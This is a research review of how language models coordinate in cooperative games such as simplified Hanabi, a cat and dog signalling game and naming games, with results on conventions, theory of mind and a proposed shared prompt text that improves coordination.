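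An agent that relies on a published convention can fail when its partner does not. Hayler and colleagues describe a game of simplified Hanabi, with three colors, three ranks and one life, between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 held a playable red 1 and a useless yellow 1, which an earlier hint had already marked as a 1. Gemini hinted "1" again to point out the red card. Many human players follow the "Good Touch Principle" of hinting only at cards that the team will eventually play. GPT-5.2 assumed from this principle that both cards were playable. It played the older one, the yellow 1, and lost the game with a score of zero.

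### Inference scores and game scores

Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-HANABI*, tried to measure theory of mind during play. They tested 14 models in five-player games, again with copies of the same model. Whenever a model gave a hint, it wrote down its reason and predicted how the recipient would interpret the hint. The recipient wrote down its actual interpretation. Another language model then scored how well these statements matched:

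- The first-order score compares the recipient's interpretation with the reason for the hint.
- The second-order score compares the recipient's interpretation with the prediction.

Every model's first-order score was higher than its second-order score. Across the 14 models, the game score correlated more strongly with the first-order score (0.76) than with the second-order score (0.58). Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner's reasons matters more for collaboration than predicting how a partner will interpret you. With so few models, though, the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

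The link between inference and game scores is also weak evidence that better inference causes better play, because a generally stronger model would probably do better on both. Some models had good inference scores but played badly. Llama-3.3-70B had a first-order score of 82 out of 100 but averaged the equivalent of 1.8 Hanabi points out of 25. Qwen3-30B had a lower first-order score, 73, but averaged 4.9 points. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average, 7.5.

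Both players were copies of one model, so their statements could also match because that model tends to explain hints in the same way. Pairing different models would help rule this out. A researcher could test whether the interpretations affect play by changing what the recipient wrote and checking whether the recipient then chooses a different card.

### Opposite signals in the cat and dog game

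Hanabi requires memory, planning and arithmetic as well as coordination, so it can be hard to tell why a team failed. Hayler and colleagues therefore used nine much smaller games. Their "text agents" read the current position and choose each action directly, while their "code agents" write a program in advance that can play either role. In the prompts, the researchers told the agents that their partner would be independently developed and asked for a policy that would work well with such a partner.

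The cat and dog game in this study has the original payoffs, so Alice can guarantee the team a total of 5 points by giving up 5 to remove the barrier, but text agents often preferred to signal with the light. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro noted in its reasoning that any code would be arbitrary, but settled on "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, reasoned that the "natural convention" was "on" for dog, as an active warning.

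Programs written by language models also coordinated well with themselves but poorly with other programs. Hayler and colleagues had Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 each write several. On average, a program scored 9.75 with itself, 2.41 with another program by the same model, and −0.51 with programs by other models. Some programs paired the alphabetically first animal with "on", while others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1 and so paired it with "off". GPT-5.2's programs scored 9.54 with each other but −3.03 with those of other models, so a model can consistently choose the same convention and still fail to coordinate with other models.

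The next table shows how often two text agents failed when both used the same model. A failure is a score of 0 or less in the cat and dog game, and 49.5 or less in the two ad hoc conventions games, where the players could get 50 points by revealing the answer in all ten rounds.

| Game | What the players have to do | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | Signal an animal, or pay to reveal it | 53% | 9% |
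| Ad hoc conventions | Signal which of two levers is correct, for ten rounds | 4% | 16% |
| Ad hoc conventions, permuted | The same, but Alice can't see which signal her button sends | 8% | 14% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Signal one of two cards, with one best code | 23% | 10% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Signal one of two cards, with two equally good codes | 21% | 20% |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that breaks if both stay on it for more than one turn | 14% | 10% |
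| Matrix Game | Pick a row and a column that meet at a cell with a reward | 34% | 22% |
| Narrow Tunnel | Swap ends of a tunnel with room for only one in the middle | 0% | 2% |
| Permuted Levers | Match levers for ten rounds, with each player's levers numbered differently | 2% | 2% |

Hayler and colleagues count both models as unreliable in the first seven games, because they think the failure rate in games this simple should be close to zero. That standard is strict, since Grok counts as unreliable in the second game with two failures in 50 (4%).

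Text agents were then told that their partner was an identical copy. This could have justified using the light if a model had a stable idea of which signal was natural. GPT-5.2 turned the light on for both animals, so the light gave Bob no information about which one it was, and the share of games in which GPT-5.2 removed the barrier fell from about 75% to 5%. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, had removed the barrier more than 95% of the time, but did so only about half the time when they saw a dog and had been told their partner was a copy.

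Changing the wording also changed the models' choices, even though the payoffs stayed the same. When the signals were a red light and a blue light instead of "on" and "off", GPT models removed the barrier more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo removed it less often. Translating the game into German made Qwen3-14B more likely to end it immediately for 1 point.

These failures could come from poor reasoning about how a partner will interpret a signal, or from not recognizing that no convention exists yet. Hayler and colleagues say their tests can't distinguish between these two causes. The models also seemed to avoid giving up the 5 points, even when their reasoning mentioned the safe option.

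### More capable models and more reasoning

Stronger models and longer reasoning don't reliably improve coordination in the cat and dog game. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a far larger relative of Qwen3-14B, always turned the light on. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.23 points at low reasoning effort and 0.86 at high effort. Inspection showed that the smaller models' extra reasoning often led to the conclusion that their partner would adopt the same code.

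More effort helped three newer models, though by very different amounts. The table shows how often each model chose to remove the barrier when playing Alice.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is more capable than GPT-5.2 but chose the safe action much less often. Google's models changed in the other direction. Gemini 3 Pro had relied on its own code, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, playing as Alice in 20 games with four different partners, scored exactly 5 every time, which is the score it would get by removing the barrier. These results give little basis for predicting how the stronger models released since then would play.

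### When the meaning of words helps

Language models do well when the words suggest only one sensible answer. In the hint-guess game, where one player shows a card to indicate which of the other's cards is the target, text agents did about as well as people. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast almost always gave the hint a person would give, even when the right hint looked nothing like the target. Only Grok sometimes failed, in the hardest version. Programs did poorly because they relied on rules such as sorting the cards.

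In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, programs that matched letters to numbers in order, with A for card 1 and C for card 2, averaged 9.53 when paired with those by other models, compared with 8 for the safe option. But the same habit lowered scores in the original Tiny Hanabi, where only the reverse code always earns 10. Some programs used that code and others used alphabetical order, so programs that averaged 9.48 with themselves averaged 6.48 with those by other models.

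Another game depends less on labels and more on working out a partner's reasons. Bob has a lever that releases either a trampoline or a tiger. Only Alice can see which it is, but Bob sees whether she jumps from a ledge before he decides whether to pull. Jumping would make sense only if Alice knew it was a trampoline and expected Bob to work that out, so when she jumps, he should pull. Standard reinforcement learning methods usually get stuck with an Alice who never jumps and a Bob who never pulls, because neither gains by changing alone. Several language models found the solution from a description of the game.

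This is better evidence of theory of mind than matching letters to numbers, because Bob's inference follows from what Alice knows and wants. The cat and dog game is harder in one respect, because Alice has to recognize that the light has no single sensible interpretation and that Bob can't know which interpretation she intends.

### Shared written principles

Hayler and colleagues propose that designers of language model agents agree on a short piece of text, instead of a training method, and each add it to their agent's prompt. They call this text a coordination-friendly definition.

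The handwritten version of the prompt instructs a model to avoid any policy that assumes an arbitrary convention. It suggests checking whether an equivalent code could replace the chosen one and whether the players could swap roles. The first check is a verbal form of the test that other-play performs by relabelling.

This text worked extremely well in the cat and dog game. All 16 pairings of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 as Alice and Bob scored 5 in every game. Without the text, the pairs averaged 3.3. When the models were shown examples of good coordination in three other games, the average was 4.3. With only five games per pair, the benefit of the examples is uncertain, but they clearly didn't make coordination reliable.

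Of the nine games played by copies of one model, the text lowered the failure rate in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and five for GPT-5.2. It helped programs much less, with clear improvements only in the cat and dog game and one other, and it didn't improve scores in simplified Hanabi.

The text also made the models too cautious. Suppose Alice and Bob play the ad hoc conventions game and learn the correct answer after each of its ten rounds. If Alice signals and Bob leaves in the first round, they earn 0.5. Bob then sees what the signal meant, and they can earn 10 in each of the remaining nine rounds, for a total of 90.5. Without the text, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 in the basic version and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With the text, both models revealed the answer every round and scored 50.

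The wording may be part of the reason, since it doesn't distinguish between assuming a code and learning one. If Bob has just watched Alice use a code, he is no longer guessing, but the code is still replaceable and so fails the first check. Hayler and colleagues point out that off-belief learning would also miss this opportunity.

Caution caused problems in other games too. At the brittle bridge, agents sometimes waited for each other indefinitely, and Grok's failure rate rose from 14% to 30%. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the average score for programs by different models fell from 9.53 to 7.10. The researchers still prefer too much caution to too little, because a wrong guess about a convention can be disastrous. But whether caution is better depends on the payoffs. In the ad hoc conventions game, the cautious players gave up almost half their points.

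Hayler and colleagues also had language models search for better wording. GPT-5.4 proposed changes, Grok 4.1 Fast wrote programs, and a critic revised the programs to follow each proposed text. They kept texts that raised the scores of separately written programs in the cat and dog game and at the brittle bridge. The search produced a single sentence recommending actions that would still be reasonable if the partner interpreted them in any of several plausible ways. As a text agent, Grok did better with this sentence than with the handwritten version. Scores between programs by different models rose modestly, but those between programs by the same model did not improve for models other than Grok.

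### Conventions in populations of models

Models that can't agree on a signal when they first meet may still develop a convention over many interactions. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with a naming game. In each round, agents were paired at random from a population of 24, and each agent chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last five interactions, and the prompt didn't mention that they belonged to a population.

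Populations of Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all settled on a single letter within about 15 rounds, while the older Llama-2-70B took longer. A simple rule of repeating a choice after success and switching after failure can explain much of this. In a version with two letters, agents repeated their choice over 99% of the time after a success and switched 97% of the time after a failure.

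Some letters became the convention more often than others, even when single agents showed no initial preference. With the letters Q and M, Llama-3.1 agents first chose M 51% of the time, which is consistent with chance, but a bias appeared once they had some history. After two failures, in which it had played Q and then M, an agent chose M 55% of the time. After two failures in which it had played M and then Q, it chose Q only 15% of the time, though this figure would also be 55% if the letters were interchangeable. Testing a model on its own can therefore miss a bias that appears when copies interact.

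The researchers also added agents that always used a rival letter, to see what share of the population it took to overturn a convention. The share ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter, while experiments with people suggest about 25%.

The naming game is well known, so the models' training data may include descriptions of it. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that these results can't be distinguished from reproduced training data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery's team agrees that this is an important concern but maintains that it doesn't explain their main findings.

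Another possibility is that the models agree because they tend to choose the same names. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a naming game with 12 smaller open models, and agents formed conventions with ten of them. At first, every agent saw the names in the same order. When each agent got its own order, seven of the eight models tested still always reached a convention, but took roughly 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The eighth took far longer and sometimes failed. Much of the quick agreement therefore came from agents making the same first choices, but they could also coordinate by responding to each other. Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled the letters for every agent, so list order can't explain their results, though a shared preference for certain letters still could.

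In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed different models in one population. They used meaningless five-letter labels and filled each agent's memory with its own model's label before the game began. Each agent then added the labels it heard from others to its memory, which held the last 20. The prompt included no reward and no instruction to agree.

In all seven model families tested, including GPT-5, Claude 5 and Gemini, populations most often adopted the strongest model's label. For example, populations of Claude Opus 5 and smaller Claude models usually adopted Opus 5's label. Populations that mixed three models of similar size from different families did not clearly favor any one model's label.

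Minegishi and colleagues explain this with a weight w for each model, which measures how strongly it favors the most common label in its memory. If xₖ is the share of the population's answers that use label k, and wₖ is the weight of the model that started with it, then

dxₖ/dτ = xₖ (wₖxₖ − Σ wⱼxⱼ²)

where τ is time, measured in units of how long it takes to replace an agent's whole memory, and the sum runs over all the labels. For three Gemma 4 models, the estimated weights are 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52 from largest to smallest. If each label starts with a third of the answers, the largest model's label initially grows at about 4 percentage points per unit of time, and the smallest model's shrinks at about 6. The researchers estimated the weights from the same games they were explaining, so the good fit isn't independent confirmation.

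An agent can take part in this process just by repeating what it has encountered most often, which requires no theory of mind. A stronger model can win because it does this more consistently.
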